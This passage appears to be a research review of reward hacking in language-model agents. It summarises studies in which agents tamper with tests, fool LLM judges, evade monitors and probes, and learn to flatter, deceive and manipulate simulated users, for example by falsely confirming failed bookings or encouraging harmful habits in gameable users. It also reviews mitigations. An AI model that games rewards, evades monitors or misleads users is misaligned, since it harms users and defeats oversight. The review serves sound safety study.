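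The two sets of problems also came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. However, a separate experiment also suggests that difficulty matters. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained an agent to write programs in an environment where it could tamper with the tests. The agent learned to tamper in every run on hard problems but in only 60% of runs on easier ones, where it took an average of 70 steps longer to learn. Making tasks easier is therefore a partial remedy, though an agent also has less to learn from tasks it can already do.

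### What exposure implies for the choice of judge

Suppose there are K possible flaws, and let p be the agent's propensity for each and f the judge's false acceptance rate. Added up over all the flaws,

Σ p·f = K × (average p × average f + Cov(p, f))

The first term depends on how often the agent gives flawed answers and how lenient the judge is overall. The covariance depends on the specific pairing of agent and judge, and is positive if the judge is most lenient towards the flaws this agent tends to produce.

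For illustration, imagine an agent that writes one flawed form in 2% of its answers and another in 0.2%. Two judges have the same average false acceptance rate, 35%, but differ in which form they accept:

| Judge | Accepts the common form | Accepts the rare form | Exposure, common form | Exposure, rare form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts what the agent favours | 60% | 10% | 3.1 | 0.05 |
| Accepts what the agent avoids | 10% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.3 |

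Only the pairing in the first row has an exposure above 1.92. The judges would appear equally safe in a test that averaged over the two forms.

Model family could affect both factors. An agent's habits come partly from the data and training it shares with related models, and Awuni and colleagues found that judges favour text they can predict easily. If that preference extends to wrong answers, a judge from the agent's family will tend to accept the kinds of wrong answer the agent already favours, the most dangerous combination of the two factors.

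This is an inference that Lyu and colleagues did not test. They deliberately made propensity independent of acceptance in their seeding, which removed any natural covariance. The agent was a Qwen model, and at least five of the seven judges were Qwen models or built on one, so the runs don't compare families either. Family is also an unreliable guide, since of the fine-tuned judge and its original, one accepted a flaw almost five times as often as the other. Measuring exposure for the intended pairing is safer than guessing it from the models' names. The measurement took 4,000 samples from the agent on each set of problems, about 5% of what one training run generates, but it covers only the flaws someone has thought to list.

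### Wrong solutions that look right

If the judge has no correct answer to compare with, ordinary mistakes can serve as flaws without any seeding. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 agents on grade-school mathematics in 12 pairings with judges that saw only the problem and the agent's solution. A judge accepted one solution in which the agent correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

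The table shows five of the pairings, all with the 0.5-billion-parameter agent. The figures are percentages. The gold check measured accuracy on 200 problems not used in training. The judge's threshold for accepting an answer was fixed at the start so that 80% of right answers passed.

| Judge | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Test answers accepted, start → step 150 | Wrong answers accepted, start → steps 101–150 |
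|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 → 33 | 47 → 58 | 16 → 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33 → 30 | 60 → 88 | 28 → 76 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33 → 21 | 59 → 94 | 27 → 89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33 → 25 | 57 → 91 | 27 → 86 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33 → 9 | 68 → 100 | 45 → 99 |

Exposure helps explain why no seeding was needed. About 77% of the small agent's early training answers were wrong, and the best judge accepted 16% of wrong answers, so about 12% of all attempts were accepted mistakes from the beginning. In the worked example above, only 1.3% of attempts were accepted claims of authority.

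The three largest judges in the table are similar in size and come from different families. The agent fooled the Qwen judge least, even though both are from the same family, which is evidence that shared blind spots don't outweigh everything else. But the Qwen judge was also the best of the three at telling the agent's right answers from its wrong ones before training, which may have hidden a disadvantage of sharing the agent's family. Across the 12 pairings, judges that were better at this before training were fooled less.

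Wang also tested whether an agent takes longer to fool its judge when the judge's ability exceeds the agent's by a wider margin. In one planned comparison, the agent instead fooled the judge 3.5 times sooner in the pairing with the larger gap. The study had twelve pairings, too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's own ability.

A control run that rewarded only correct answers raised the 1.5-billion-parameter agent's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, whereas no judge produced a clear gain. The 0.5-billion-parameter agent did not clearly improve even with correct rewards, so the judges did not necessarily cause its lack of progress in the table. The weaker judges probably did cause its losses, because its accuracy stayed at 32% in the control run.

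Answers that fool one judge often fool others. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B judge its own answers and then trained it to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share of accepted answers rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Other models then judged the wrong answers from before and after training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training (%) | After (%) |
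|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the agent's own judge) | 65 | 91 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76 | 92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 57 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 44 | 55 |

The Llama judge was much less affected than the others, but the Gemma judge was not, so using a judge from a different model family does not guarantee protection. Zhou produced this large effect by making the agent answer without written reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Low accuracy leaves room for a large gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the agent's accuracy, because that gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. When the agent reasoned in writing, the gap was only 9 to 13 points.

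Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the agent's reduced its false acceptance rate from 71.9% to 1.2%. Merely telling it to recompute the answer did not have this effect. A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. The method therefore needs a judge that can solve the task and an answer that is easy to compare. It would suit calculating the cheapest fare better than a long conversation with a customer. It also doesn't catch mistakes that the judge and agent share.

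Letting the judge reason more generally has less certain benefits. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* is a study of open-ended tasks.

In this 2026 paper, agents trained with non-reasoning judges hacked the reward severely, while agents trained with reasoning judges built from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B kept earning higher scores from a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b. Most of that improvement came suddenly, after 700 to 1,000 steps. Because gpt-oss-120b is also a language model, the agents may have found either better answers or a way to fool both judges.

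### Judges that apply a rubric

Open-ended tasks rarely have a gold check, which makes it hard to tell when reward hacking begins. To address this, Wang and colleagues, who did not run the 12 pairings, added a known bias to the reward. One judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scored each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A second copy looked for one chosen feature, and any answer that contained it earned a bonus of 0.5. The team used the first judge's score alone to measure quality, although that score may have its own biases.

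The team trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and health questions with four features: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. The agent exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations of task and feature. The odds ratio in the table compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in poor answers.

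| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The agent tended to exploit features sooner if they accompanied good answers, as the covariance between quality and bias would predict. Exposure measured before training does not capture this effect. However, there were only six runs, and the two in which exploitation began late both involved self-praise, which may be slow to spread for other reasons. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agent did not exploit the other two combinations because it rarely produced the feature, which would fit the exposure account, but they did not test this.

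The late flaw did the most damage. On a health benchmark, the untrained agent scored 42.8, an agent trained without the bonus 47.4 and the self-praising agent 36.1. On an instruction-following benchmark, the corresponding scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7. Yet the self-praising agent trained on the instruction tasks scored slightly higher than the untrained one on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark judged by a language model. The team suggests that this judge may give high scores to the same habits, in which case such a benchmark would not reveal the problem.

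### The KL penalty and gradient regularization

An agent can also learn to fool a judge that has the correct answer, without seeding. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 agents on grade-school mathematics with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the judge. The judge saw the correct answer and the agent's reasoning and gave a score from 1 to 5. The score rose sharply, while accuracy peaked early and then fell as the agent filled its answers with stray formatting. A graded score may make this easier than the yes-or-no verdicts in Lyu and colleagues' unseeded runs, because the agent can work towards exploiting a flaw in small steps.

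The researchers compared two ways to limit the damage and repeated the experiment with a rule-based reward. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Judge, 0.5B agent | Judge, 1.5B agent | Rules, 0.5B agent | Rules, 1.5B agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularization | 20.7 | 1.9 | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 | 44.2 | 72.4 |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0 | 67.8 | 56.2 | 75.7 |

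Without a KL penalty, the larger agent, which started as the same model as its judge, lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. The penalty prevented this but helped the smaller agent much less. When the reward came from reliable rules, the penalty lowered the smaller agent's score by about 8 points, so it limited useful learning as well as reward hacking.

Gradient regularization instead changes the objective to

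J(θ) − γ‖∇J(θ)‖²

where J is the average reward, θ stands for the agent's parameters, ∇J measures how steeply the reward changes with them, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent can move as far from its starting point as it likes, but training favours regions where small changes to the agent barely affect its reward. The idea is that a judge's confusion over a particular piece of formatting creates a narrow peak in the reward, while a real skill creates a broad one. In the unregularized run, the gradient did grow as the hacking began.

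The method requires calculating a second gradient after a small shift in the parameters. In one of the team's experiments, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the answers.

Gradient regularization is weakest when the judge's flaw is broad. If a judge accepts almost any confident report of a completed booking, many different wordings earn the reward, and the method might even favour them. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not observe it. Their proof also assumes continuous actions, whereas text is discrete. Even with gradient regularization, the agents that learned from the judge finished 15 and 8 points below those that learned from rules.

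### Blocking known flaws and watching for others

Once developers know about a flaw, they can write a rule that rejects attempts to exploit it. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with one flaw blocked this way, and the agent exploited a different flaw in all four. In two of these runs, the blocked flaw was the one the agent had originally exploited first, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

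Exposure correctly predicted the replacement or continuing flaw in three of the four runs, while the false acceptance rate alone predicted none. In the fourth run, the judge accepted answers with the predicted flaw 30% of the time, barely above its 26% acceptance rate for all the agent's answers, so training barely reinforced the flaw. Developers who rely on rules should therefore block all listed flaws with high exposure at once, although the rules will not catch wrong solutions that merely look right.

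Wong and colleagues used two kinds of monitor to detect reward hacking while training Qwen3-4B. One was a language model that read the agent's outputs, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that read the agent's internal activations. The agent lost reward when a monitor detected hacking. In the programming environment, most agents still learned to hack. Some made their hacks look innocent to the language model, and others changed their internal activations in ways that misled the probe.

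A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of its success. For comparison, the researchers simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels, so the errors had no pattern for an agent to learn. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as the real ones or better, even when the real ones were at least as accurate at the start.

More capable language models were harder to evade, but using a monitor from another developer gave limited protection. After agents trained against a Qwen monitor, its accuracy on their outputs fell by 43%. Accuracy also fell by 30% to 34% for monitors from three other developers that were not used in the training.

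Weak penalties didn't stop the hacking, but strong ones gave agents more reason to evade the monitor, and under the strongest settings some agents stopped producing correct answers. Dropping suspicious attempts from training instead of penalizing them stopped agents from learning to mislead the probe through their activations, although they could still exploit hacks that the probe missed. Dropping attempts brought no benefit when the monitor was a language model.

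Wong and colleagues then combined a more sensitive threshold, easier problems and a stronger language model in two other environments. Compared with unmonitored training, the combination reduced flattery of patients' mistaken diagnoses by 23 percentage points and invented facts in biographies by 86 points. An improved probe reduced invented facts by only 9 points. The researchers knew the loopholes in advance and tested only one small agent. They warn that monitoring is no substitute for a well-designed environment.

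A monitor can also be used only to raise an alarm. Wang and colleagues built a monitoring agent that searches training logs for changes between early and late outputs. It found the hacking in all six runs where the reward was exploited and identified when it began to within 20 steps on average, while simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three. Because the monitoring agent's findings don't enter the reward, training doesn't reward the other agent for evading it, but someone still has to stop the run and repair the reward.

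### Replacing the judge with a measured distance

Some training goals don't need a verdict from a language model. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), an agent predicts what the environment will return after each of its actions, and the reward depends on how close the prediction is to the real reply. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, supplies the distance

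d = 1 − cos(E(predicted reply), E(real reply))

where E is the embedding and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The reward is 1 if d is below a threshold and 0 otherwise.

The researchers compared this reward with verdicts from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model that saw both replies. They then measured the percentage of whole tasks that the agents completed. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld and Qwen3-8B on τ²-bench.

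| Reward for predictions | ALFWorld | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Embedding distance | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Judge, yes or no | 14.5 | 31.3 |
| Judge, graded score | 3.6 | 33.7 |

The judge sometimes rewarded hacked predictions, and on ALFWorld, training on its graded score made the agent worse. Training on the embedding distance was also good preparation for ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for completing the task. Agents prepared this way reached 87.9% on ALFWorld and 43.7% on τ²-bench, compared with 81.0% and 38.0% without the preparation.

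The method replaces the judge only for scoring predictions, so something else must still decide whether the agent completed its task. It also needs real replies to compare the predictions with, which systems such as TRUSTEE don't have. An embedding may place two booking confirmations close together even if they name different seats, so the reward could miss the detail that matters most. Weaker agents may also benefit less. On τ²-bench, Qwen2.5-7B struggled to turn better predictions into better decisions.

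## Training runs in which the agent learns to manipulate simulated people

A simulated user who rates the agent is also a judge, but sees only what the agent writes, not the tools' replies. The user's opinion can change during the conversation, so the agent can earn a better rating by influencing the user instead of doing the task. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained agents on such ratings and found that the agents learned to flatter, mislead and steer simulated users.

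### Four settings and what the agent learned in each

The agent was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In most settings, the same model also played the user and gave the ratings. When users asked for advice on a risky choice, Llama still wrote their messages, but GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings and decided what the user did next, because Llama was not realistic enough.

Williams and colleagues trained the agent with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from individual replies labelled good or bad. Each round had four steps:

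1. The agent held 160 conversations in each environment, starting from situations that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written.
2. The user model rated each reply from 1 to 10. The reward was the expected rating, Σ k·P(k), where P(k) is the probability that the model gave to rating k.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. KTO made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second group less likely.

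The researchers derived the thumbs from ratings because language models were bad at giving occasional thumbs when asked to.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | to encourage the habit |
| Booking | dislikes errors and can't see that the booking tool has failed | to claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
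| Risky choices | is unsure about trying something harmful, and enjoys it if they do | to leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| Political questions | prefers answers that fit their ideology | to agree, even with extreme views |

Before training, the agent behaved well except in some conversations about risky choices. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. The selection in step 3 helps explain why it appeared so quickly. If users rate a false confirmation above an honest report of failure, a single false confirmation in 160 conversations will be among the ten that count as thumbs up. Agents may also produce such replies more often than one would expect. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools. Agents hid their failures without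 any training of this kind, and prompts meant to prevent this had only a limited effect.

The booking tool always failed, so an honest agent could not earn a good rating. In a real system most bookings would succeed, and an honest agent would usually be rated well. But on any task where the tool fails, GRPO would still compare lies with honest reports and reinforce the lies.

These results don't depend on KTO. Williams and colleagues got similar ones by fine-tuning the agent on only its best-rated conversations, though more slowly and less reliably. The conversations they trained on lasted one or two turns. With up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much further.

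### How the agent singled out the users who rewarded harm

Many people in therapy would prefer a hard truth to a chatbot's approval of their drinking, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users rated harmful encouragement highly, while the others rated sound advice highly. A short profile in the agent's prompt described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

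Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the agent learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A short calculation shows why rarity gives so little protection. Suppose encouragement raises the rating by g if the user is gameable and lowers it by l otherwise, and let q be the probability that this user is gameable, given everything the agent has read. Encouragement then raises the expected rating if

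q·g > (1 − q)·l

If the agent can't tell users apart, q is 0.02 for everyone, and encouraging them raises expected reward only if g is more than 49 times as large as l. If the profile reveals the user's type, q is close to 1 for a few users and close to 0 for the rest, so the agent can raise its expected reward by encouraging only those few, however few they are.

The word "gullible" might have given the agent an obvious hint, so the researchers tried other cues, with equal numbers of gameable and other users. In one version, the two groups differed only in their favourite colour. The agent learned to encourage users who liked red and advise those who liked blue, and did so faster than with the original profiles. The researchers suggest that describing someone as gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful at first.

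In another version, the opening information was the same for both types of user, so the agent had to work out the user's type from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. This fits the calculation, because an agent that is unsure will sometimes misjudge q. The agent therefore needs a feature that correlates with the ratings, but that feature doesn't have to relate to vulnerability. The colour experiment doesn't show that the agent could find an arbitrary feature like this when only 2% of users are gameable.

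### Gemma agents and the choice of simulator

Since the agent and most of the simulated users were the same Llama model, the agent might have exploited a quirk of its own model family. Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-2 models as the agent, at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and problematic behaviour again rose considerably. Their appendices list only one set of simulators for each setting, so the Gemma agents presumably faced the same Llama and GPT-4o-mini users. If so, an agent can learn to manipulate a simulated user from a different model family.

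Repeating the experiment with Gemma can't show whether manipulation is easier when the agent and the simulated user come from the same model family. The researchers tuned the training settings less thoroughly for Gemma and regard those results as a lower bound. They also didn't train the same agent against different simulated users, the comparison a developer would need to choose a simulator.

*FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), varied which model simulated the user. Depending on the simulator, a DeepSeek assistant was sycophantic in 38% to 42% of conversations, a Gemini assistant in 67% to 72%, and a GLM assistant in 57% to 64%. With 100 conversations per combination, differences this small could be chance. Another type of failure in the same benchmark became much more common with stronger simulators, so the choice of simulator can affect results.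 None of the assistants had been trained against these simulators, so the stable sycophancy rates are only weak evidence that the choice matters little in training.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples from public safety datasets into every round of training. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

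The second was a filter, in which GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and removed harmful ones before the agent learned from them. The researchers tried a short prompt, a long list of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict threshold, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best.

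The filter failed in two ways. In therapy talk and political questions, it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the agent learned from borderline ones that got through and still went on to produce clearly harmful replies. For bookings and risky choices, the filter often missed the problem. It stopped the agent from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the agent learned to discourage users from booking at all. After a failed flight search, for example, the agent might raise doubts about the weather at the destination. The user never learned of the error and had less reason to complain.

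The filter didn't help in the booking setting, even though its input included the failed tool call and its prompt gave hiding errors as an example of deception. Wong and colleagues also saw no benefit from dropping attempts that a language model flagged. A narrower check might work better in the booking setting. The record includes the tool's error, so the reward could depend on whether the agent reported it. Steering the user away from the booking would then no longer avoid the penalty.

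### Why standard tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues tested the trained agents on two public benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxic language. The scores often hardly changed from the untrained model's, even for agents trained with only gameable users. The therapy agent trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the untrained model.

One reason is that these tests contain nothing that would trigger the behaviour. The sycophancy tests check whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests another, or praises an argument more when the user says they like it. The toxicity test asks the model to complete unfinished sentences. None includes a user whose profile suggests they will reward harmful encouragement. In a spot check without such a profile, a trained therapy agent advised a user against trying methamphetamine. When the researchers added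 two lines describing a user who was too dependent on the chatbot, it recommended the drug.

However, the behaviour wasn't confined to the training tasks, since agents trained on advice about risky choices also lied about bookings. A test that resembled either setting would probably have found a problem, so the results are better evidence of what these tests measure than of how narrow the agents' habits were.

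Mixing in safety data made this worse because it improved the therapy agent's test scores but left most of its harmful behaviour in place. A developer who relied on the scores would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

Reading the agent's reasoning may not be a better check. Williams and colleagues asked a therapy agent, trained with 10% gameable users, to reason in writing before it replied, which it had not done in training. The reasoning almost always defended the harmful advice as good for the user. With one extreme profile, in which thousands of doctors were certain that the drug would kill the user, only one of 20 responses advised against taking it. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, though they caution that written reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer. They also needed an elaborate prompt to get more than vague justifications.

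### Agents that compete for a simulated audience

Gameable users had preferences that rewarded harmful behavior. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied the more ordinary incentive of winning customers, voters or readers. Its agents, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies. Each person compared two messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. The agents had instructions to stay truthful.

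El and Zou fine-tuned each agent on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, text feedback, the agent also learned to predict what the audience members had thought. GPT-4o then checked the messages against the source material. The table gives the results for text feedback. The lead is the trained agent's win rate against the untrained one, minus 50 percentage points.

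| Task | Agent | Lead (points) | False claims before (% of messages) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

The clearest harm was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing false claims rose from about 17 to 49 of 1,024. In one example, a report of at least 78 deaths became a report of 80. False claims became less common in Llama's posts.

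The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* reports relative increases, which make some of the changes look larger than they were. Its 14% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two checks it found the same rate before and after training. The abstract also pairs this rise with a 6.3% gain in sales from the other training method, and pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

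El and Zou also tested whether real people had the same preferences as the simulated audience. Participants preferred the trained Llama agent's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in simulation. This is good evidence that the agent learned to write descriptions that appeal to people. GPT-4o found a false claim in fewer than 3% of the trained agent's pitches, so almost all of the advantage must have come from something else, and the result isn't evidence that people reward deception.

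Changing only how the prompt described the audience altered which harms appeared. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic details such as age and income, the agents' win rates still improved. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in campaign statements still rose, by 18% and 19% on average in relative terms. But election disinformation showed no average increase, compared with 25% before, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell by 6% instead of rising by 22%. The harmful habits an agent learns may thus depend on how its users are described during training.

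### What later systems do with simulated users

Developers continue to train agents with simulated users, and some mention the risk. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) names targeted manipulation as a danger of optimizing for simulated feedback, and trains its assistants with a user model fine-tuned on what real people wrote. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that off-the-shelf simulators tend to agree with an agent's errors, which the agent can exploit, and proposes training the simulator to behave more like a person. Both papers rely on earlier work for evidence of the danger.

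More human-like simulated users would help more against flattery than against false reports. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) trains agents on airline and retail tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the customer. Like a real customer, it doesn't see the names, arguments or results of tool calls. A false confirmation therefore looks the same to it as a true one, as it did to the far weaker Llama users. A more capable simulator can't detect a lie without access to the facts, so the reward has to come from something that has that access.

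In Phan and colleagues' system, the reward comes from the task, and the simulator stays fixed while the agent trains. But the agent also learns from coaching notes on its individual replies, and these notes draw on the simulated user's private thoughts and reactions. A reply that pleases the user without helping with the task could still get favourable notes. Training agents with and without the notes and comparing how honestly they report failures would show whether this happens.

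*Evolving Deception* (2026) found that agents drifted towards deception even without a simulated user's rating as the reward. The agents revised their own strategies while competing in a simulated bidding contest, and deceptive strategies prevailed although the agents were not prompted to deceive. Language models did the auditing, so the findings depend partly on how those models classify deception.

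### Whether the simulated users were designed to be gameable

An obvious objection to the experiments by Williams and colleagues is that they wrote the gullibility into the prompts and then found it. How much this matters varies by setting:

- **Therapy talk and political questions.** The objection is strong here. In one version of the therapy setting, the rating prompt stated that a gameable user wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend. The political prompts stated that users would prefer answers in line with their ideology. The agent learned to satisfy preferences that the researchers had specified.
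- **Risky choices.** The researchers decided that users who tried the harmful activity would enjoy it, which led to better ratings later in the conversation. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic.
- **Booking.** The objection is weakest here. The rating prompt stated only that the user disliked errors and long or repetitive replies. No prompt told the user to believe false claims. But the agent's own instructions pointed out that users couldn't see error messages, which may have made the lie easier to find.

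Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. They consider it plausible that a minority of people give such feedback, because some like to have their views confirmed, judge advice by its immediate effect or deliberately reward bad behaviour. They don't claim that most people do. The targeting experiment is central to their reply because it suggests that a small minority is enough for manipulation to emerge.

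The reply is convincing about the size of the minority but less so about its consistency. Every gameable user in the simulation had a fixed preference for harmful encouragement, and every conversation received a rating. Real people rate few of their conversations, and a person who wants approval for gambling one day may resent it the next. Sparse, inconsistent feedback would make it harder for an agent to learn whom to target. But a popular chatbot would collect far more conversations than these experiments used, which could make up for the noise. Only an experiment with less consistent users could show which effect is larger.

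The researchers could test the objection by removing the stated preferences from the rating prompts, leaving the users' profiles unchanged and training the agent again. If the agent still learned to encourage harmful habits, the simulator's tendencies would be responsible. For a developer who trains agents on simulated ratings, the simulator's influence matters more than whether real people are equally gullible, because the agent will exploit whatever weaknesses the simulator has.

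Evidence from real people is indirect. Williams and colleagues did not train on real users' feedback because of cost and ethical problems. They cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and programming questions. In *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), a study with 120 participants, manipulative wording changed people's behaviour, and appeals to authority had the strongest and longest-lasting effect. The study does not show that people would rate the manipulative model higher.

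The booking result is the most likely to carry over to real users. Customers can't see a failed tool call, and a customer who believes the flight is booked has good reason to rate the agent highly. They would find out when no ticket arrived, but by then the agent might already have trained on the rating.
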